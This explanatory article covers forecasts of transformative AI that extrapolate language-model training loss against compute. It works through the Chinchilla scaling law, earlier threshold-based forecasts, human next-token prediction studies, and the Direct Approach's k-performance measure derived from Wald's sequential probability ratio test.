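# Dating transformative AI by extrapolating training loss against compute

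## What does it mean to date AI from its training loss?

Some forecasts of advanced AI start from how well language models predict text. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing. Its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that writing, falls along a regular curve as developers use more computation for training. Forecasters extend the curve to a loss that they take to mark human-level or transformative ability, work out how much computation a model would need to reach that loss, and estimate the year when somebody will have that much. The best-developed forecast of this kind is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, set out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023).

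Transformative AI is AI that would, once in wide use, bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. This definition leaves open how the system works and whether it resembles a person. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a narrower definition. As Epoch AI's 2022 summary explains, it required a single trained model that, once many copies were at work, would change the course of history at least as deeply as industrialisation did. Neither definition mentions text prediction, so a forecaster who uses training loss has to work out how loss relates to such a change, and this step involves the most guesswork.

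### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens that came before. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so it is larger when that probability is lower. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, imagines a vocabulary of three tokens, to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. The penalty is −ln 0.89, or about 0.12, if the third token comes next, and −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, if the first one does.

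The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over a long text. Suppose the model gave four successive tokens of a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, so the loss is 2.5 bits per token. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the same loss is 1.73 nats per token. Losses below are in nats unless stated otherwise.

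Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.73 (or 2^2.5), which is about 5.7. A model with that perplexity does as well, on average, as one that had narrowed the next token down to 5.7 equally likely candidates. Because perplexity is exponential in the loss, a drop of 0.1 nats anywhere on the curve cuts it by about 10%.

Williamson argues that we can expect training loss to track ability because prediction can require any amount of understanding. He blanks out one symbol in a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. A mathematician who sees only the paragraph can tell that the symbol must name a point, but not which point. One who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain. A model that reliably fills such gaps has in some sense followed the proof. This makes it plausible that very low loss requires real competence, but it doesn't establish how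 low the loss must be.

Loss also depends on the text being predicted, so a loss figure means little unless the reader knows what that text was. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had a loss of 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 1.11 on a collection of mathematics problems.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, training data or compute. The one that the Direct Approach uses comes from the paper that introduced Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final losses with

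L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never reaches. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters cannot represent the text exactly. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The sum of these two terms is the loss gap, which is the loss minus E.

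Putting three models' sizes into the formula shows how its terms trade off. The losses below are calculated from the formula and may differ from those each developer measured on its own data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
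| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

Gopher used 60% more compute than GPT-3 but improved on its loss by about 0.01 nats, because the extra compute went into parameters when the limiting factor was data. Chinchilla used roughly as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It beat Gopher across a large range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This suggests that the predicted improvement in loss came with an improvement in something people care about.

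The exponents are small, so reducing the loss takes a lot of compute. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 11.9 times as many tokens. Doing both halves the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss, and takes about 91 times as much compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the formula's published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly, and gave corrected ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refitted the formula with an improved procedure. The refitted curve described the original runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When larger runs were held out, its predictions for them got worse as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs grew. Forecasting transformative AI means extrapolating across a much larger gap.

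### Counting training compute

The last column of the table uses the rule of thumb that training takes about 6ND FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each of the N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this reasoning, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, counts operations the same way.

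The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The GPT-3 paper estimated that this was typically under 10% of the total for the models it considered. Hoffmann and colleagues counted compute more fully for six models and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. This error is trivial next to the other uncertainties in these forecasts, which run to many powers of ten. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones.

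### Entropy and the loss gap

Text can be hard to predict because the predictor is ignorant or because the writer could have gone on in several ways. Williamson's other example, the opening of a 1909 algebra book, which introduces a monkey called Genius, is hard for the second reason, and no amount of skill would make a reader sure of the next word. Entropy measures this second kind of uncertainty. It is the average surprise left for a predictor that knows the true probabilities, so it is the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach.

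Whatever a model loses beyond the entropy comes from having the wrong probabilities. That excess is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Writing p for the true distribution and q for the model's,

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q).

If a sentence continues with "yes" or "no" equally often, the entropy of the next word is 0.693 nats. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has an average loss of 0.916 nats. The difference, 0.223 nats, is the KL divergence, which would fall to zero if the model learned the true even odds.

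The formula for cross-entropy and the Chinchilla law are each a floor plus an excess. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) proposed matching the terms, so that the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data and the loss gap estimates the KL divergence. The Direct Approach depends on this match. If it holds, Chinchilla's gap of 0.25 nats measures how different its text is from human text, and one can ask what a gap of 0.05 would mean.

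E may not equal the entropy of natural text. Henighan and colleagues stated that equating the two requires assuming that a transformer (the standard design for language models) could match the true distribution exactly with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. They also wrote that even the largest language models of the day gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 and identified it with the "entropy of natural text". A commenter on Barnett's blog post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), objected that E is only the limit for one architecture, one training regime and one collection of text, and that another architecture would have a different limit. Barnett agreed in part. He replied that E should converge on the entropy with a rich enough class of models,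 but that real models have a limited context window (the stretch of text they can take into account at once) and probably would not reach it.

The objection matters in practice because the method uses the gap between a model's loss and E, the irreducible loss, and E is most of the loss. An error of 0.05 in E is only 3% of E, but it is a fifth of Chinchilla's gap and could be all of the gap of a much better model.

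A second consequence troubled Barnett more. If human level means writing exactly as people do, the gap must be zero, which on the fitted curve takes infinite compute. He avoids this by placing the threshold slightly above E, but that leaves open how far above E it should be.

### From a loss to a year

Every forecast of this kind goes through the same four steps.

1. Fit a curve that relates loss to training compute.
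2. Choose a loss threshold, the loss or loss gap that will count as human-level or transformative.
3. Read off the compute requirement, the amount of compute at which the curve crosses the threshold.
4. Project when a developer will have that much.

The last step usually uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A training method that halves the FLOP needed to reach a given loss counts the same as doubling physical compute. Forecasters therefore project training spending, the price of computing and algorithmic efficiency together.

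A toy calculation can start from Chinchilla in 2022, with a gap of 0.25 nats and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and arbitrarily assume that a model with half that gap would be transformative. Such a model would need 91 times Chinchilla's compute, or about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that two forecasts, Cotra's and a later one by Tom Davidson, had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 91-fold increase takes three and a half years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in Epoch's later data, it takes less than two. Halving the gap again would require another 91-fold increase and take just as long.

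Extrapolating the loss is easy arithmetic, but the forecast date depends mostly on the second step, choosing the loss at which AI counts as transformative. The scaling law gives no reason to choose half of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the irreducible loss, or a tenth of it. Barnett and Besiroglu translated the gap into k-performance, roughly the number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model's output from a human expert's.

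### Why the method is called direct

Cotra's report, usually known as Bio Anchors, was the leading forecast when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. It has the same last step but gets its compute requirement from biology, reasoning that the human brain proves some amount of computation suffices. Cotra considered six hypotheses about that amount. The lowest is based on what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32, and after adjustment has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The highest is based on all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 animals alive at a time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), for 10^16 seconds, which comes to 10^41 FLOP. The other four lie in between. They start from the brain's processing power and differ mainly in how much training data a model would need. She gave 5%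 weight to the lowest hypothesis and 10% to the highest, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Her median date was about 2050.

Barnett and Besiroglu objected that the combined distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which made it a weak guide to dates. They also considered it hard to test, because it forecast only the end point and no milestones that people could check along the way.

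Cotra had considered forecasting AI progress by judging how impressive systems are and extrapolating their rate of improvement. She set this aside mainly because it was "extremely unclear what exactly the y-axis refers to", and different people would have different intuitions about it. Barnett proposed putting cross-entropy loss on that axis. Loss has a definite unit, and scaling laws already relate it to compute, so a forecaster can derive a compute requirement from the curve without using brains or evolution as a reference point. This is why the method is called the direct approach. Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the existing models were probably worse.

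## How did the first forecasts choose a human-level loss?

Four forecasts published between 2017 and 2021, before the Direct Approach, tried to relate human ability to text prediction. Each defined human level differently. Shen and colleagues looked for the loss at which a model's sentences pass as human. Gwern Branwen guessed how much better than GPT-3 a person would be at predicting text. Lukas Finnveden used test scores, and Matthew Barnett used the entropy of English.

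### Shannon's guessing game

Some of the numbers behind these forecasts go back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated the entropy of printed English in 1951. Because he had no good enough model, he asked his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver to guess each next letter in passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson until they got it right. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the previous 100 characters were known.

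To convert bits per character to perplexity per word, a forecaster multiplies by the average word length, about 5.5 characters, and raises 2 to the result. Shannon's limits then become perplexities of 10 and 142, so the range is wider than it looks in bits per character.

### Sentences that pass as human

In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) asked how low a model's perplexity must be before people take its sentences for real ones. They trained 24 models on newspaper text, from simple word-counting models to the largest recurrent neural network that would fit on their graphics card. They took 400 sentences that the models had not seen, kept the first eight words of each, and had the models finish them by always picking the most probable next word. On a crowdsourcing site, 288 people rated a mix of these completions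 and the original sentences from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score was the number of its sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0.

The original sentences scored 7.95, and the best model, with a perplexity of 33.6 per word, scored 3.51. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores, with perplexity on a logarithmic scale, and extrapolated that a model would match the originals at a perplexity of 12. They noted that Shannon's lower limit, which they took as 0.648 bits per character, gives almost the same number (2^(0.648 × 5.5) = 11.8, at 5.5 characters per word). They concluded, without giving a calculation, that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research, which would mean 2027 to 2037.

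The cubic fits the 24 models well, with an adjusted R² of 0.953, but this is little evidence of how scores change beyond their range. The models' losses span about 2.2 nats per word. The extrapolation continues 1.0 nats below the lowest of these, to a score more than twice as high as any model had reached, and a cubic can bend a lot over that distance. The scores were also erratic near the start of the extrapolation, where the three models with the lowest perplexities (33.6, 35.9 and 37.5) scored 3.51, 1.54 and 2.60, respectively.

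There are also two problems with using 7.95 as the human score. First, raters marked quite a few of the original sentences as clearly not human, because they were unusual, contained technical terms or had been garbled in processing. Shen and colleagues therefore regarded their result as a minimum that a perfect model would have to exceed. Second, the score only sets a standard for finishing one newspaper sentence, and a model could meet it without being able to write a coherent page.

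### Half of GPT-3's loss

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on AI scaling, made a forecast in an online discussion in 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3. The only benchmark he could find for comparing people, GPT-2 and GPT-3 was LAMBADA, which involves supplying a missing word that depends on a whole passage. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 on it, or 1.92 when given a few examples first. OpenAI had put human perplexity at 1 to 2 without giving a source, and Gwern thought it was closer to 1. He concluded that GPT-3's error was roughly twice a human's, and assumed that the same would hold on web text.

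For the curve he used a power law from the GPT-3 paper,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Half of that is about 0.86. Because 0.048 is such a small exponent, a thousand times more compute cuts the loss by only 28%, and getting down to 0.86 takes 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

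Gwern turned this into a date in two ways. For the first, he assumed that the compute used in the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. A 2.2 million-fold increase takes 21.1 doublings, or about six years. Starting from 2020, that gives 2026. Gwern rounded up to 22 doublings and got 2027, which he thought a little unlikely.

The second started from cost. He took GPT-3's cost as $5 million, so a model with 2.2 million times the compute would have cost about $11 trillion in 2020. He then used an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months to calculate when the cost would fall to $1 billion. That is a reduction by a factor of 11,000, or 13.4 halvings, which would take just under 18 years and gives a date of 2038.

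The same threshold on the same curve gives dates 11 years apart because the two calculations make different assumptions about spending. The calculation with the later date assumes a developer can spend up to $1 billion. The earlier one sets no limit, and if costs fall only as fast as the later one assumes, the model of 2026 would cost about $500 billion to train. Each tenfold increase in the budget makes the 2038 date 4.4 years earlier.

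The halving time matters as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 model evaluations that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Using 8 months instead of 16 moves the forecast from 2038 to 2029. The paper's 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months would put the date anywhere from 2022 to 2044.

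The threshold is less certain than any of this. LAMBADA gave Gwern a ratio of perplexities, and he applied it to the loss. Halving the perplexity means subtracting 0.69 nats from the loss, which would put human level at 1.04. Under the same power law, reaching that loss takes about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly a fiftieth of what he calculated, and the two dates become 2024 and 2030. The LAMBADA figures don't establish whether "twice the error" should mean twice the perplexity or twice the loss. Gwern suspected that a factor of two was too small, since benchmarks tend to be narrow.

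His power law also has no irreducible loss, so predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows, and any threshold can be reached with enough compute. The Chinchilla law, published two years later, has an irreducible loss, E, of 1.69, so under that law no amount of compute would bring a model to 0.86. The two laws describe loss on different collections of text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a target about half the later estimate of E is hard to defend.

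### Scores on benchmarks

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) plotted test scores against loss and asked how far the loss would have to fall before the scores got close to their maximum. This meant he didn't have to say what loss a human has.

His data came from the GPT-3 paper, which gave results for eight models of different sizes on dozens of benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the best achievable, and averaged them within each category. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, more than the small ones needed for their size, so the small models looked too good next to the large one. Using loss gets round this if two models with the same loss do equally well on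 the tests, whether they got there through size or through data. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption and was happy to make it. (Later evidence on the link between loss and test scores is mixed enough to need separate treatment.)

Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss, but three did not. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose sharply. Scores on ANLI, a set of questions that people had written specifically to fool language models, had barely begun to improve at GPT-3's size. Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves that had their midpoint at 50%. He thought the straight lines would probably prove too optimistic above about 90%. The S-shaped curves were his median guess, though he suspected that they bent too early.

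To convert loss into compute, Finnveden had to choose between two of OpenAI's scaling laws, which contradict each other at large sizes. One gives loss as a function of compute alone, as Gwern's did, and the other as a function of parameters (N) and data (D). Beyond about a trillion parameters, the first law predicts that a model can reach a given loss with less compute than one pass over the necessary data would take. Finnveden therefore used the second law and counted 6ND FLOP for a single pass. Another set of constants from the same OpenAI paper would have made his compute estimates two to five times larger.

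Finnveden found that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered his estimate to $10–100 billion to account for better algorithms, partly offset by possible shortages of data, and expected cheaper hardware to bring it down to $1–10 billion over the following five to ten years. He gave no year, but his estimates imply that a large company would become able to afford such a model between about 2025 and 2030.

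Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens. He worried less about the supply of text because he thought books, other web pages and private data such as email could expand it at least tenfold if doing so was profitable enough.

He did not think that a model at this level would be transformative. He thought it could easily be adapted to customer service, routine assistant work and looking up or summarising research, for under a cent per word if the cost of running models fell tenfold, but that it would probably not automate most of the economy. The model size at which scores approached the maximum was close to the median size that Cotra had derived from the brain, and he took this as some evidence that her median was about right. The two estimates share little apart from their scaling laws, so the agreement is interesting, but Cotra's 80%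 range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so many other estimates would also have fallen within it.

In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM to his graph. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, it took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so its results could test less than one of the five or six orders of magnitude he had extrapolated over. In 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, though he had GPT-4's scores for only a handful of the benchmarks.

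### The entropy of English

In his first forecast, from 2021, Barnett defined human level as a loss equal to the entropy of the language, the lowest loss any model can achieve. He acknowledged that a model with that loss would technically be superhuman. For the entropy, he used Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character.

Barnett extrapolated against date rather than compute. He collected record results from Papers With Code, a website where researchers logged benchmark scores, and kept the language-modelling benchmarks that had at least five records, including one from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the record entropy against its date and found when the line would reach 0.6. The median crossing was in June 2022 and the mean in December 2024, but the character-level version of Penn Treebank (a small collection of mostly newspaper text) did not cross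 until 2034. Barnett summarised that a human-level language model would arrive some time in the mid-2020s, with a lot of uncertainty. He added that he was only extrapolating and that this was not his considered view.

He also tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 bits, which moved the crossing date for any one benchmark by a few years at most, while the choice of benchmark moved it by more than a decade. He acknowledged that he had not estimated the entropy of each benchmark's own text, that users had submitted the records and might have missed some, and that several recent records came from models trained on extra data.

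Extrapolating in a straight line is a bigger problem than any of these. Under the Chinchilla law, steady growth in compute halves the gap between the loss and the entropy of text at regular intervals but never closes it. A straight line has the record loss falling by the same amount every year, so it reaches the entropy on a definite date and then falls below it, which is impossible. Near the entropy, a method like this will nearly always give a date that is too early.

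Other forecasters expected slower progress. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best perplexity per word on Penn Treebank by the end of 2024. The community forecast, from 18 forecasters, stood at 19.9, slightly better than the 20.5 GPT-3 had already scored. A loss of 0.6 bits per character would correspond to a perplexity of about 10. Metaculus annulled the question without settling which forecast was closer.

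The next table puts the thresholds into one unit, using 5.5 characters per word for Shen's figure and 4.5 characters per token for Gwern's.

| Forecast | What counts as human level | Bits per character | Curve | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | Sentences rated as highly as real ones | 0.65 | Cubic fit of ratings to perplexity | 2027–2037 |
| Gwern, 2020 | Half of GPT-3's loss | 0.28 | Power law in compute, no floor | 2027 or 2038 |
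| Finnveden, 2020 | Near-maximum benchmark scores | No single value | Linear and S-shaped fits of scores to loss | About 2025–2030, implied |
| Barnett, 2021 | The entropy of English | 0.6 | Straight lines over time | June 2022 (median), December 2024 (mean) |

Whether GPT-3 meets Barnett's threshold depends on the text. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token on web text is about 0.55 bits per character, already better than the threshold, but its perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank is about 0.78 bits per character, well short of it. The threshold is therefore not much use for judging ability until somebody fixes the text and measures its entropy, which none of these forecasters did.

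### How well do people predict text?

Gwern's threshold also assumes that people predicted text better than GPT-3 did. The usual evidence was a slide by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which compared GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 with a human figure of 12. The 12 came from Shen's study, which used a different set of newspaper text and estimated the figure with the cubic extrapolation, without having anyone predict words.

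Shlegeris, Roger and Chan (2022), in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, properly compared people with language models. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and built a website that revealed a random web document one token at a time. Players guessed each token before seeing it. The players were Redwood's staff and advisers and members of a Facebook group, paid $30 an hour. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same text. A model with 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, beat every player but one, who had made only 70 guesses.

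Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The result also agrees with an earlier neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the task was to predict a podcast transcript. The 50 people in that study together reached 28%, and GPT-2 reached 36%.

The later paper, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, puts GPT-3 at 56% instead of 49%, with the human figure unchanged. Its final version, revised after peer review, adds a comparison using only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, because people are not used to guessing where tokens will split a word. This shrank the gap considerably. The researchers could not tell whether this was because word fragments are hard for people or because the filter also removed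 rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Guessing the likeliest token is still not what a model trains to do. Its loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers therefore ran a separate test to estimate human perplexity indirectly. They showed people a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one produced by GPT-2 small, and asked how likely it was that a given one was real. Each answer gives a ratio r(x), the number of times more likely the person considers token x than the true token. Probabilities must add up to 1, so

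probability of the true token = 1 / (sum of r(x) over all tokens x)

where the true token itself contributes 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens and someone thought the two wrong ones were half and a quarter as likely as the right one, their probability for the right one would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. With 50,000 tokens the researchers could not ask about every one. They drew about ten per passage from GPT-2 small, which mostly proposes plausible tokens, and weighted the answers to make up for the tokens they had left out.

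On 1,640 such comparisons, people did worse than every language model in the test, including a toy model with two layers. This is much weaker evidence than the guessing game, for several reasons:

- It treats all the participants as if they had the same probabilities in their heads, and combines their answers.
- It punishes poor calibration. Someone who knows which token is right but says 80% where 99.9% would be justified gets a bad perplexity.
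- The form offered only 11 answers, from 1% to 99%, so nobody could call a token a thousand times less likely than another. Coarser rounding made the models' measured perplexity much worse as well.
- Some players found the scoring rule hard to understand, and may not have given their real opinions.
- With so few draws per passage the method tends to underestimate perplexity, by up to 0.5 bits in the researchers' checks. This error works in the humans' favour.

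The researchers said they had no good way to measure human perplexity precisely and claimed only that it was high. One of them later wrote that peer review had shown the original results to be slightly overstated, especially the comparison with GPT-2 small. He was still confident that people do worse than the smallest models anyone uses in practice to generate text.

Small models matched people at predicting the next token without understanding the world as people do. This rules out human next-token prediction as a threshold, since a forecaster who used it would have concluded that AI reached human level around 2019, with models that could not keep a story consistent for a page. It also weakens the argument for the threshold, which was that matching people at predicting text would require that understanding.

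Predicting text is a different task from writing it. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all of them, and much of its loss depends on things readers hardly notice, such as whether an author prefers "that's" to "that is". Models also have far more text to draw on than people do. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while some models train on 15 trillion. A model can probably supply the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can retrieve a name exactly from thousands of words earlier. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched how long people spent reading each word. In studies since then the relationship has reversed, because models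 assign high probability to words that surprise human readers. Lowering the loss now makes a model's predictions less like a human's, and there is no human-level loss further down the curve.

Barnett accepted the finding but disputed its importance. Commenting on the Redwood post, he argued that people build language models to compete with human writers, so the natural test is whether a judge can tell long generated text from real text. He compared this with a robot that learns tennis by imitating professionals. He would call the robot human-level if it played as well as they do, but not merely because it predicted a professional's next muscle movement better than people can. Redwood's researchers replied that his test was close to Shen's, which they had just criticised. Another commenter objected that if the standard is whatever humans write, humans meet it by definition and no model could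 be better than them.

Barnett kept the judge in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, where he described the Direct Approach as building on his 2021 forecast, with scaling laws replacing the straight-line extrapolations. The approach doesn't require measuring how well people predict text.

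## How does the Direct Approach turn a loss into a length of text?

Under the Chinchilla law, a model would need infinite compute to reach the threshold in Barnett's 2021 forecast, *Forecasting progress in language models*. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu therefore set a weaker requirement. They asked how small the loss gap must be before a judge cannot tell the model from a human over a useful length of text.

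The Direct Approach divides 1.76 by the loss gap in nats to get the average number of tokens a perfect judge has to read to be 90% sure. Chinchilla's gap is about 0.25 nats, so the judge would need about seven tokens.

### Weighing the evidence

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, knowing only that a human and a model are equally likely to have written it. The judge is ideal, meaning that it knows the probability p that a human would write each token and the probability q that the model would.

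By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human by p/q. If the next word is one that a human would write with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.1, the odds double. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of a human = ln(p(x₁)/q(x₁)) + ln(p(x₂)/q(x₂)) + …

The sum starts at zero because the two sources are equally likely. The word in the example adds 0.69. A word with probability 0.05 for a human and 0.06 for the model would subtract 0.18.

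The judge stops when its confidence in either direction reaches a chosen level γ, which happens when the log-odds reach ±ln(γ/(1 − γ)). At 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1 and the thresholds are ±2.20.

Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War to check batches of shells while firing as few as possible, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). He and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so a human judge can at best match the ideal one. *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) gives a short proof of the lower limit on the average number of observations.

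### The average stopping length

Each token moves the log-odds by ln(p/q). If the text is human, the average move is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. This sum is the KL divergence of the model from human text, which the Direct Approach takes to be the loss gap. So the log-odds drift towards "human" by an average of one loss gap per token, with a lot of noise.

Wald's identity connects this drift to the stopping point. If the steps of a random walk are independent and have the same average, then

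average total distance = average number of steps × average step.

This holds even though the number of steps depends on what the judge has seen, as long as the judge never uses future tokens to decide when to stop.

The average total distance follows from the thresholds. A judge that stops exactly at 90% confidence, having started from even odds, is right 90% of the time whichever source the text came from. On human text it therefore finishes at +2.20 nine times out of ten and at −2.20 the tenth time. The average is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Dividing by the average step gives the stopping length:

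average tokens read = (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL divergence

Barnett and Besiroglu derive the same relationship in more steps. Their printed derivation has some slips, including a wrong sign and a line with ln γ where the log-odds should be, so a reader who follows it literally will not get these numbers.

| Confidence | Evidence needed (nats) | Tokens at a gap of 0.25 | Tokens at a gap of 0.01 | Tokens at a gap of 0.001 |
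|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 2 | 55 | 549 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 7 | 176 | 1,758 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 18 | 450 | 4,503 |

The confidence required of the judge matters fairly little, since raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the length by only 2.6. The length is inversely proportional to the gap, so a model with half the gap can write twice as much before the judge is sure. This solves Barnett's problem of needing infinite compute, because any finite length of text corresponds to a gap above zero.

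The derivation also assumes that the judge stops exactly on a threshold, but in practice the last token carries the log-odds past it. TU Berlin puts the typical excess at around a nat, and a judge that overshoots is right more often than the threshold requires. That excess is significant relative to the threshold of 2.20, so the figure of seven tokens for Chinchilla is rough. The overshoot hardly matters when the gap is tiny and each token carries little evidence.

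### What k-performance measures

Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's k-performance. It is the average number of samples of the model's output that a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert doing the same task. The judge can be arbitrarily strong, with tools and unlimited time.

Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster, where one sample is one move. A grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell its play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so in any single game the program would be very hard to identify, and they expect it to play about as well as a grandmaster or better. The compute needed to train it would then be an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster-level chess. It is only an upper bound because a program can play superbly in a style that no human would mistake for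 a human's. (Whether being indistinguishable really implies being competent is a separate matter.)

An average of 250 moves is a looser standard than it may seem. With an ideal judge, it corresponds to a divergence of 0.007 nats per move. If each move carries only a little evidence, the log-odds after n moves are roughly normal, with a mean of n × 0.007 and a variance of twice that. An ideal judge guessing after 40 moves would be right about 65% of the time, and after 250 moves about 83%. Barnett's blog post describes k-performance as the length over which a judge cannot reliably tell the two apart. That description is fair if "reliably" means 90% of the time, but 250 moves from a model with a k-performance of 250 can still contain plenty of evidence.

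### Human judges

No real judge knows p and q. A developer could supply q, but nobody can write down the probability that a human would continue a given paragraph with a given word. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for weaker judges with a slowdown factor, S. After each token, a human judge shifts their log-odds by only 1/S of the correct amount, so

k-performance = S × 1.76 / loss gap

at 90% confidence. A factor of 10 would raise Chinchilla's k-performance from 7 tokens to about 70, or two or three sentences. The value of S was a guess in 2023, though they proposed an experiment to measure it.

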